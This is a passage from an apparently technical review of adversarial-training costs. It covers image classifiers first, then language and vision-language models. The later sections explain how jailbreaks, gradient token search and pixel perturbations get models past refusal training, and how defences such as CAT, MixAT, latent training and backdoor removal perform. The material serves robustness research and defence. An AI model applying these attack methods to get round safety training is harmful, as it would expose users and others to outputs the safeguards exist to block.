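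To test whether the seven directions matter to real attacks, they ran AutoAttack on an undefended network, with perturbations of up to a tenth of the image's ℓ2 length. It succeeded on 28.01% of images. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay along the seven directions lowered the success rate to 9.20%, while removing the part along seven random directions lowered it only to 25.42%. The perturbations are clearly concentrated in the directions that the method identifies. However, seven random directions contain less than 1% of a typical perturbation's squared length, so they are a weak baseline. The input gradient's direction would have been a stronger one.

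The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for networks with different training. The budget is a fraction of the image's ℓ2 length.

| Budget | Ordinary | Householder | PGD, 3 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

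At a budget of 0.075, Johnson and Rim's method achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that 40-step training did, with far less computation. This is more informative than the result they emphasise, that their method matches PGD training at budgets up to 0.02. The undefended network is within 0.4 points of the best result at those smaller budgets, so it is hard to distinguish one method from another there.

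The approximation falls further behind at larger budgets because its description of the network is accurate only near the original image, and a large perturbation switches many ReLUs on or off. It also did much worse under the ℓ∞ norm, with 12.57% accuracy at a budget of 0.15, compared with 47.76% for 40-step training. All these experiments used MNIST, and Johnson and Rim don't claim that the approximation would be accurate enough on larger images.

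## Deciding how much computation robustness is worth

More efficient training methods reduce the computation needed for robustness, but a developer still has to decide whether the extra computation is worthwhile. That depends on how much robust accuracy it adds, how much ordinary accuracy the model loses, and how serious errors under attack would be.

### What more computation buys

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the return on computation for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, then fitted a formula to the results. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images, the TRADES loss on test images is about

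L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E.

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, but E remains however large both become. B and E depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones. With a perfect image generator, B would be 9.89 and E would be 0.48. With the best generator available, B is about 7.5 and E is about 0.56.

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, including ten attack steps per image. A second formula, 1.2575 − 0.7496 L, converts the loss L into accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, which is usually about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. If the developer divides the computation optimally between network size and data, the formulas together give these predictions for the best generator.

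| Training operations | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73% |
| 10²² | 76% |
| 10²³ | 78% |
| 10²⁴ | 79% |
| No limit | 84% |

Each tenfold increase in computation removes only about a quarter of the loss that scaling can still remove. Even with a perfect generator, accuracy would level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics cards of 2024. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude. Another formula they fitted to the same experiments gives a limit of about 87%.

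Their best network had 366 million parameters and took more than 10²¹ operations to train. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on ordinary images. Careful planning also helped a network less than a third the size of the previous record holder reach 71.59% with the same training budget, compared with the record holder's 70.69%.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) went slightly further with a different type of network. It reports training speeds on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The training times below follow from those speeds, assuming 50,000 images per epoch.

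| Network | Epochs | Training time | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2, 85 million parameters | 2,000 | 2.6 h | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 7.9 h | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2, 302 million parameters | 2,000 | 8.5 h | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 42.7 h | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Raising robust accuracy from 71.3% to 75% took 16 times as much machine time as reaching 71.3%. With about eight hours available for training, the smaller network was the better choice.

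In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier with a billion parameters on more than a billion images. This was feasible because they used small images and weak attacks for most of the training and finished with a short stage on larger images. In their tests on a smaller network, shrinking the images from 224 to 112 pixels per side cut computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by only two points. Using one attack step instead of three in the first stage halved the computation and made no difference to robust accuracy, as long as the final stage used three.

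Scaling up ordinary training is no substitute for adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in the attacks' success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a fall of 13.4 points. These effects overlap because the larger models tended to be trained on more data. The attacks used masks, corruptions and changes of style, with no gradients and no limit on the size of the change. The results are useful to a developer worried about unusual images, but they provide little evidence about robustness to PGD, which reduces the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks to almost zero.

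### Attacked images that mislead people

To investigate why accuracy under attack should level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues tested three members of their research group on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. The three people's accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. Assuming they would classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit for networks.

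The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning the original label no longer matched what people could see. Some had become unrecognisable. In others, the attack had in effect produced a picture of a different animal, and most viewers made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

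Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the attacks targeted the network rather than human vision, so the close match with the formula may be partly luck. But the invalid images are good evidence that a budget of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 pictures. The definition of an adversarial example assumes that the true label stays the same within the budget, and for about 7% of the test set it apparently didn't. A developer who uses computation to make a network robust on those images is making it give the wrong answer.

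### The best results by late 2026

The highest robust accuracies published by late 2026 appear to be these.

| Benchmark | ℓ∞ budget | AutoAttack | No attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 74.97% | 95.76% | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.07% | 82.45% | Wu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 71.0% | 83.9% | Wang, Li and colleagues |

The ImageNet budget is half that of the others, so the rows aren't directly comparable. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models, lists lower records of 73.71% for CIFAR-10 and 42.67% for CIFAR-100 because it doesn't include Wu and colleagues' networks.

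RobustBench includes a CIFAR-10 model called MeanSparse, which kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. That would be the record, but an attack that replaced MeanSparse's added component on the backward pass lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. RobustBench therefore reports the lowest known accuracy for each model alongside its AutoAttack result. Wu and colleagues tested their best networks only with AutoAttack, so an attack adapted to those networks could lower their accuracy too.

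### The price in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report the models' accuracy on ordinary images but not the accuracy that ordinary training would have achieved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. It uses several baselines, including the best and the median ordinary model on a public leaderboard, the best ordinary model available when the robust model came out, and an ordinary model with the same architecture. The table shows how many percentage points the robust models fell short of these baselines on average.

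| Benchmark | Robust models | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to same architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The gap is almost the same whether models are compared by year or with the best model, because ordinary accuracy on these benchmarks peaked early.

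The gap to the best model is the accuracy a user would give up by choosing a robust model over the best one available. It overstates the effect of adversarial training, since the best ordinary models often have stronger architectures and more data. The same-architecture gap is a better estimate of that effect, although Bunzel had to substitute a related architecture for 94 of the 184 models he could match. The last column excludes those 94. Even exact matches can differ in training data and methods. For ImageNet, Bunzel used ordinary networks trained with an older recipe, so a modern baseline would probably make the gap larger.

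These averages also include many old models. Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is only 3.7 points behind the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison, and Wang, Li and colleagues' ImageNet network is 7.1 points behind.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Bunzel cites a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and colleagues for the view that robustness necessarily reduces accuracy. In the earlier two-measurement example, ignoring the fragile measurement made the classifier more robust but less accurate. More training data wouldn't help there, because the classifiers with and without that measurement already made the best use of the measurements they relied on.

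Robustness can also conflict with accuracy when an attack changes what an image shows. If an attack can turn a picture of a horse into one that looks exactly like a dog, a classifier that still labels it "horse" will also mislabel some real dogs.

It is less certain whether photographs resemble the two-measurement example. People classify ordinary pictures well and seem to cope with most valid attacked ones, which suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust using only the visible content. Much of the present gap may therefore exist because networks haven't learned this content well enough.

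Wu and colleagues trained the same network for the same number of epochs with different mixtures of real and artificial images. With only the 50,000 real images, it reached 77.16% accuracy on ordinary images and 56.85% under 40 steps of PGD. When 90% of the images were artificial, drawn from a set of 50 million, both figures rose by about 17 points, to 94.40% and 73.77%. Larger networks and longer training also raised both.

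Some of the ordinary accuracy lost in adversarial training is due to poor tuning. Lowering the TRADES weight β from 5 to 3 raised ordinary accuracy from 93.39% to 94.35% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.98% to 71.31%. Lowering β further raised ordinary accuracy but slightly reduced robustness, which is the usual trade-off.

More data and larger models shrink the trade-off, but nobody has removed it at these budgets. A developer with a small dataset and no good image generator should expect a loss closer to Bunzel's averages than to the latest records.

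### A worked budget

Suppose ordinary training of an image classifier takes 100 GPU-hours. The following figures are also assumptions:

- The training set has a million images, and training lasts 100 epochs. At three forward passes' worth of computation per image, a GPU-hour covers three million forward passes.
- The developer updates the product every month for two years and runs AutoAttack on 5,000 test images each time, without retraining the model from scratch.
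- Half the test images withstand AutoAttack and need all 8,800 forward passes. The passes for the other half are few enough to ignore.
- A GPU-hour costs $2.

By the earlier formula, adversarial training takes 1.67 times as much computation as standard training with one attack step and 7.67 times as much with ten. Each AutoAttack run takes 22 million forward passes, or 7.3 GPU-hours.

| | Ordinary | Single-step | Ten-step |
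|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 h | 167 h | 767 h |
| 24 AutoAttack runs | none | 176 h | 176 h |
| Total | 100 h | 343 h | 943 h |
| Price | $200 | $686 | $1,886 |

Evaluation makes up half of the single-step total, so reducing training computation alone has limited effect. The developer could run AutoAttack every three months, for a total of 59 GPU-hours, and use a faster screening test in between. Talluri describes one that measures how well a network separates the classes internally. It is about 30 times faster than PGD and ranks models similarly to AutoAttack, but its creators validated it only on convolutional networks.

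Lost accuracy may still cost more than the extra computation. Assume the model makes ten million predictions over the two years, an ordinary mistake costs one cent, and adversarial training lowers accuracy by 8.5 points, as in Bunzel's ImageNet comparison. The robust model then makes 850,000 extra mistakes, which cost $8,500, while the extra computation for ten-step training and evaluation costs $1,686.

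Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that half the attacks on the robust model fail, and that each successful attack costs the defender $100. The robust model saves an average of $50 per attempted attack, so ten-step training pays for itself after about 204 attempts. If a successful attack costs only $1, breaking even takes more than 20,000 attempts.

Single-step training saves $1,200 compared with ten steps. If it lowers robust accuracy by two points and each successful attack costs $100, 600 attempted attacks cancel the saving. Accuracy on unaltered images can matter more. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 comparison, N-FGSM was 3.8 points less accurate on these images than PGD training with weight averaging. Under the assumptions above, that loss would cost $3,800, over three times the saving.

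A better single-step method could reverse this result. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% robust accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 benchmark, compared with 50.49% for PGD training, and no collapse in four runs. A developer who has to train three single-step models to get one stable result would use 500 GPU-hours, while one run with three attack steps would take 300. Three steps may well be enough for ImageNet, since the four main networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) all had three-step training.

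### Costs paid at every prediction

Adversarial training adds computation when the model is first trained and whenever it needs full retraining. The finished network takes no longer to classify an image than an ordinary network of the same size. At three million forward passes per GPU-hour, ten million predictions take about 3.3 GPU-hours.

Other defences do extra work on each image, so their computation grows with the number of predictions. Randomised smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies would take about 3,300 GPU-hours for the same predictions. The 667 extra GPU-hours used by ten-step training would be enough for only about two million smoothed predictions. Smoothing provides a proof of robustness for each image, so it can still be worth the computation for a small number of important decisions.

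Diffusion purification also runs at every prediction. If cleaning an image were equivalent to 100 forward passes, the extra computation would exceed that of ten-step adversarial training after about 20 million predictions. Purification's benefits are also less certain. The purification method in *NADD* (2026) did better than adversarial training under AutoAttack but worse under PGD averaged over random draws, which is the more informative test because purification is random.

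For a heavily used model, using more computation in training and less on each prediction can reduce the total. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation. In their example, that adds 77 GPU-hours of training and halves the computation per prediction, so the total is lower after about 460 million predictions.

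### When multi-step training is worth paying for

Multi-step white-box training is easiest to justify when someone has a reason to attack the model and a successful attack would do a lot of harm. The case is also stronger for a model that will be deployed for a long time, because the computation spent on training is spread over more predictions. Publishing the weights strengthens it further, since the developer can't limit how often other people query their own copies.

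If the main worry is accidental change, such as blur, bad lighting or a partly hidden object, random augmentation is a better use of computation. It needs no attack steps, but mainly protects against changes like those in the training set. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned networks for three epochs on a mixture of ordinary images and images covered by coloured patterns. The networks then handled patterns of other shapes, but not of other colours.

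Single-step training suits a developer who expects some attacks but lacks the compute for multi-step training, or who needs to compare many designs before training the final one. The developer should still test the finished model with multi-step attacks, because single-step training can lead to catastrophic overfitting.

When attackers can reach the model only through a service, and simple tricks work as well as gradient-based attacks, protection outside the model may prevent more harm per dollar than making the model itself robust. The developer can limit queries, check users' identities, or have a person review high-stakes decisions. These measures don't lower the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, though they may delay or annoy honest users.

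Even a robust model may need such protection. The best CIFAR-10 network still fails on a quarter of images under attack. If the failures are independent, an attacker who needs only one success and can choose among ten images will find a vulnerable one about 94% of the time. An attacker who has the weights can search in private and submit only the image that works. Adversarial training is therefore most useful when attackers can't choose their starting image, as when they have to get one particular photograph past a filter.

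## Using input gradients with language and vision-language models

Gradient attacks are harder to run on text than on images, and harder to use in training, because a word can't change by a small amount the way a pixel value can rise by 1/255. If a language model also accepts images, the attacker can perturb the image, which is a continuous input.

### Why gradients don't lead to words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers that the rest of the network works on. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that tokenisation isn't differentiable, so the backward pass has to stop at the embeddings. An attacker can compute a gradient there, but following it almost always leads to a point that isn't the embedding of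 any token.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and the prompt contains a token at (1, 0). The nearest other token is at (0.6, 0.8), a distance of 0.89. A gradient step of length 0.05 might move the embedding to (0.97, 0.04). The model can compute an output for this point, but no text produces this embedding. Replacing it with the nearest token's embedding gives (1, 0) again, which undoes the attack.

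To change the text, the attacker has to replace one token with another, and the gradient at the original token may not predict the effect of such a large change. The gradient can suggest promising replacements, but the attacker has to run a forward pass to check whether one works. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 positions to fill, there are 640,000 ways to replace one token and about 10⁹⁰ ways to fill all 20. Search methods try a tiny fraction of these and still need many forward passes. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,565 forward passes and only 5 backward passes per example for a token search used in training.

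The attacker's goal usually differs too. Most of this research concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. These attacks are targeted, since they raise the probability of a particular harmful answer. They often have no perturbation budget in the usual sense, because the added text doesn't have to be unnoticeable.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

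*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) classifies adversarial training methods by whether they perturb tokens, embeddings or intermediate-layer activations. The best-known token-level method is R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024. It searches for adversarial text during training, which takes a lot of computation.

Xhonneux and colleagues skip the search for text and run PGD on the embeddings. In their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y. If E(x) is the request's list of embeddings, the attack looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

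log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i.

The method sets ε to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's size. The parameter update makes y more likely and ŷ less likely under the perturbation. The method also trains on ordinary conversations, because without them a model can learn to refuse everything. A variant, CAPO, doesn't need ordinary conversations because its loss keeps the model close to the original.

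Ten attack steps take 10 forward and 10 backward passes. R2D2's search takes 128.5 times as many passes per example, and its whole training run used 299 times as many as CAPO's. The ten-step attack still takes most of the computation in training. Xhonneux and colleagues train only small matrices added to frozen weights, so an update takes about as much computation as two forward passes instead of three. Ten attack steps raise the total per attacked example about elevenfold, while one step would only double it. In their test with CAPO, one-step training gave similar robustness with a slightly worse trade-off against usefulness.

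It isn't obvious that training on embeddings that no text can produce should protect against real text. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the same fine-tuning without attacks gave no robustness, so the perturbations matter. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under token search, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation comes from only four models.

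Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theoretical explanation. They analyse a simplified transformer that sees N example points and predicts the value of a new one. An attacker may alter the last M examples by up to ρ each. After training with an embedding budget of ε, the model's error under attack is at most

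O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε lowers the bound, so training at the embeddings can help against attacks on the input itself. The argument has gaps, though. The singular values come from the trained matrix and may change with ε, and a lower bound on the worst case doesn't guarantee a lower error. Their formula for the model's prediction also shrinks towards zero as ε grows, if the embedding matrix stays fixed. A model trained with a very large budget would then resist attacks by ignoring its input.

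Something similar happens in practice. Fu and Wang trained six models with CAT and tested them with several attacks. The table shows how often a gradient-based token search succeeded and, after adjusting for length, how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model.

| Model | Attack success, before → after | Answers preferred, before → after | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
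| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 76.9% → 36.7% | 16 min |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 91.0% → 15.8% | 16 min |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 86.7% → 67.5% | 16 min |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 86.0% → 45.7% | 15 min |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 91.1% → 77.1% | 13 min |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 64.0% → 41.8% | 6 min |

Every model became more robust but less useful, and Mistral lost most of its usefulness. Fu and Wang tried to improve the trade-off by penalising uneven singular values. This raised Mistral's preference rate to 29.1% but lowered Llama 3.1's to 29.7%. They also reduced the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, so some of the gains in usefulness may come from that change rather than the penalty.

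### Perturbing activations inside the model

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the network. If f is the earlier layers and g the later ones, the attacker changes g(f(x)) to g(f(x) + δ), using PGD to find the perturbation δ. The attack can be untargeted or targeted. Researchers hope that deeper activations represent concepts more directly, so that one perturbation can stand in for many different texts.

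Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, found that perturbing four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit, usually worked better than perturbing one. They trained Llama 3 8B against these perturbations combined with embedding attacks. Token search then succeeded 0.9% of the time, compared with 3.9% after ordinary training to refuse harmful requests. Attacks that used another language model to rewrite the request succeeded 3.3% of the time instead of 14.3%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 63.9% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of the harmless requests in their own test.

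They also used the method against backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave harmfully. Ordinary preference training barely weakened some of the backdoors. Adding latent attacks removed the harmful behaviour much more effectively, even though the researchers didn't use the triggers in training. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) uses latent attacks to make a model's answers more consistent when a user rewords a question.

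The amount of computation depends on how often the developer renews the attack. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 PGD steps and four parameter updates per round. If the original weights are frozen and only small added matrices are trained, each round takes about five times as much computation as the same four updates without an attack.

### How large the savings are

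Sheshadri and colleagues calculate that their training took nine times as many passes as ordinary refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. R2D2 therefore took about 730 times as many passes as their method, but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours. Much of the difference between these ratios probably comes from processing many candidates at once, as with query attacks on images.

*MixAT* (2025) reports an even smaller gap, a factor of roughly ten. For Zephyr 7B, R2D2 took 128 GPU-hours and CAT took about 13. A developer can therefore expect to cut machine time by a factor of 10 to 40, not several hundred.

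*MixAT* proposes another compromise between text and embedding attacks. During training, it replaces about half of the harmful requests with persuasive rewordings, then perturbs the embeddings of all the requests, reworded or not. Rewording takes little computation, and it moves the starting point of the perturbation to other points that real text can reach. The table compares the methods on Zephyr 7B. The third column counts a harmful request as successful if any of the attacks tested worked on it.

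| Training | Gradient token search | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | none |
| R2D2, tokens | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| CAT, embeddings | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| Latent | 45.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% | $8 |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with token search | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

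Recent evaluations thus find that gradient search on text isn't always the strongest test, so gradient-based results alone can overstate a model's safety.

MixAT gives the best balance in this table, but its advantage in usefulness doesn't hold for every model. On Llama 3 8B, it reduced the rate at which at least one attack succeeded to 25%, compared with 82.5% for CAT. But in a test designed to expose excessive refusal, it answered only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 48.4% for CAT and 98% without a defence. Sheshadri and colleagues' released model answered 63.6% of the same requests but 99.8% of those in their own test, so an easy set of harmless requests can greatly understate how much usefulness a model loses when it is made robust.

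The attack figures are also imprecise, because each comes from only 40 harmful requests. Under the attack that repeatedly rewrites a request, Xhonneux and colleagues measured a success rate of 40% against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. *MixAT* reports 7.5% against the released R2D2 and 42.5% against the released CAT, which reverses the ranking. *MixAT* also reports that retraining the latent-trained Llama 3 model with the public code didn't reproduce the released model's robustness. The retrained version failed under at least one attack on 67.5% of requests, compared with 40% for the released one.

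As with images, a developer can't save computation by preparing all the attacks in advance. *MixAT* reports that when every training attack was generated on the original model, the rate at which at least one attack succeeded doubled on both Zephyr and Llama 3. Training on shorter attacks may be a better way to save computation. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that training against added text of one length can protect against added text that is quadratically longer.

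### How images restore a continuous path

A vision-language model takes both images and text. An image encoder turns the image into vectors, and another component passes these to the language model. In LLaVA, a widely studied open model, that component is a simple projection into the space of word embeddings. The vectors don't have to match any token, and every operation from the pixels to the output is differentiable. An attacker can therefore choose an output text, compute the gradient of its probability with respect to each pixel value, and run ordinary PGD.

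*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) describes two earlier studies in which small changes to an image manipulated a model's output. In one, from 2023, attacks on the text input often failed against models trained to refuse harmful requests, but image changes could still control the output. In the other, perturbations of 1/255 were enough to manipulate an open model's captions.

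In their own experiment, published in December 2025, Fox and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 questions about photographs. They used untargeted PGD with 5 to 30 steps at six ℓ∞ budgets. The table shows accuracy at five of these budgets.

| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
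| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Llama's largest loss was 10.4 points, at a budget of 4/255. The run at 255/255 used a different sample of questions, on which Llama's accuracy without an attack was 41.6%. At budgets up to 16/255, Llama lost a larger share of its original accuracy than LLaVA did. Fox and colleagues still conclude that Llama was more robust in relative terms, because its accuracy fell by fewer points at large budgets. Meta reports 75.2% accuracy for Llama on the full dataset, so something in the setup probably lowered its accuracy even before the attack.

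The attack also looks weak, since the results fail two of the earlier checks for a stuck search. Llama's accuracy was higher at a limit of 128/255 than at 4/255, and LLaVA still answered half of the questions correctly at 255/255, where any image is allowed. A model can guess some answers without the image, and the scoring accepted any answer that contained a correct one or was part of one. The results still show that both models are vulnerable, but they don't measure how vulnerable. For comparison, *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists an accuracy of 0.0% for a LLaVA-1.5 model under attack on the same question dataset.

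### Making the image encoder robust

Since the attack enters through the image encoder, a developer can train the encoder adversarially without changing the language model. FARE fine-tunes the encoder so that attacked images produce nearly the same vectors as the originals. It needs no labels, and the new encoder can replace the old one directly. Delta2-LLaVA uses adversarial training both when the encoder first learns from web images and when the whole model learns to follow instructions.

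McDonald and colleagues report that the attack that reduced LLaVA's accuracy to 0.0% left the FARE version with 23.0% and Delta2-LLaVA with 61.0%. Training with the lighter method can be quick. To make the encoder of a larger reasoning model more robust, they used two PGD steps per update and 24 images per batch. The version they highlight took 4,500 updates, or about 108,000 images counting repeats.

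### Spending computation when the model answers

A developer can also let the model reason longer about each input. In a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues, this made language models more resistant to many text attacks but helped much less against image attacks. Adversarial images fooled OpenAI's o1 model 46% of the time with little reasoning and 39% with the most reasoning tested, according to McDonald and colleagues.

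In an October 2025 study, McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps only if the model can still make sense of the attacked image. In one test, they asked about an object's colour, shape or texture and used PGD to try to force a chosen wrong answer. They compared a plain prompt with one that repeated, five times, an instruction to trust a written description of the object if the image disagreed. The table shows the average number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded, over 12 combinations of image and question.

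| Model | 16/255, plain | 16/255, instructed | 64/255, plain | 64/255, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | no success | no success | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The instruction slowed the attack most on Delta2-LLaVA. When PGD succeeded there, it changed the picture itself, making a round ball look like a cube, much as attacks on robust CIFAR-10 networks can produce a different animal. But needing 63 steps instead of 25 only makes the attack take longer, and no attack ran for more than 100 steps. The step size was 0.1 at both budgets. If that is on the same scale as the pixel values, each step was larger than the entire 16/255 budget, so the attack may have missed successful perturbations of Delta2-LLaVA.

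A second test used 200 adversarial images that other researchers had made using substitute models. The models being tested chose among 30 labels, either immediately or after reasoning for up to 500 tokens.

| Model | Unaltered, direct | Unaltered, reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
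| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

McDonald and colleagues conclude that only the robust models gained significantly on attacked images. That conclusion depends on their strict threshold of 0.01, because ordinary LLaVA's gain of 6.5 points has a p-value of 0.042, which would be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The robust models gained 9.5 and 11 points, and 200 images are too few to establish such small differences between gains. The reasoning model's results also support the conclusion, because thousands of reasoning tokens per image made it significantly more robust only after its encoder had received adversarial training.

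The robust encoder FARE raised LLaVA's accuracy on attacked images by 18 points without any extra reasoning, while reasoning alone raised it by 6.5. On unaltered images, FARE lowered accuracy by 8 points and reasoning raised it by 12.5, though reasoning made every answer take more computation. McDonald and colleagues also cite work in which longer reasoning made models more vulnerable when attackers could see the reasoning or when the models acted autonomously.
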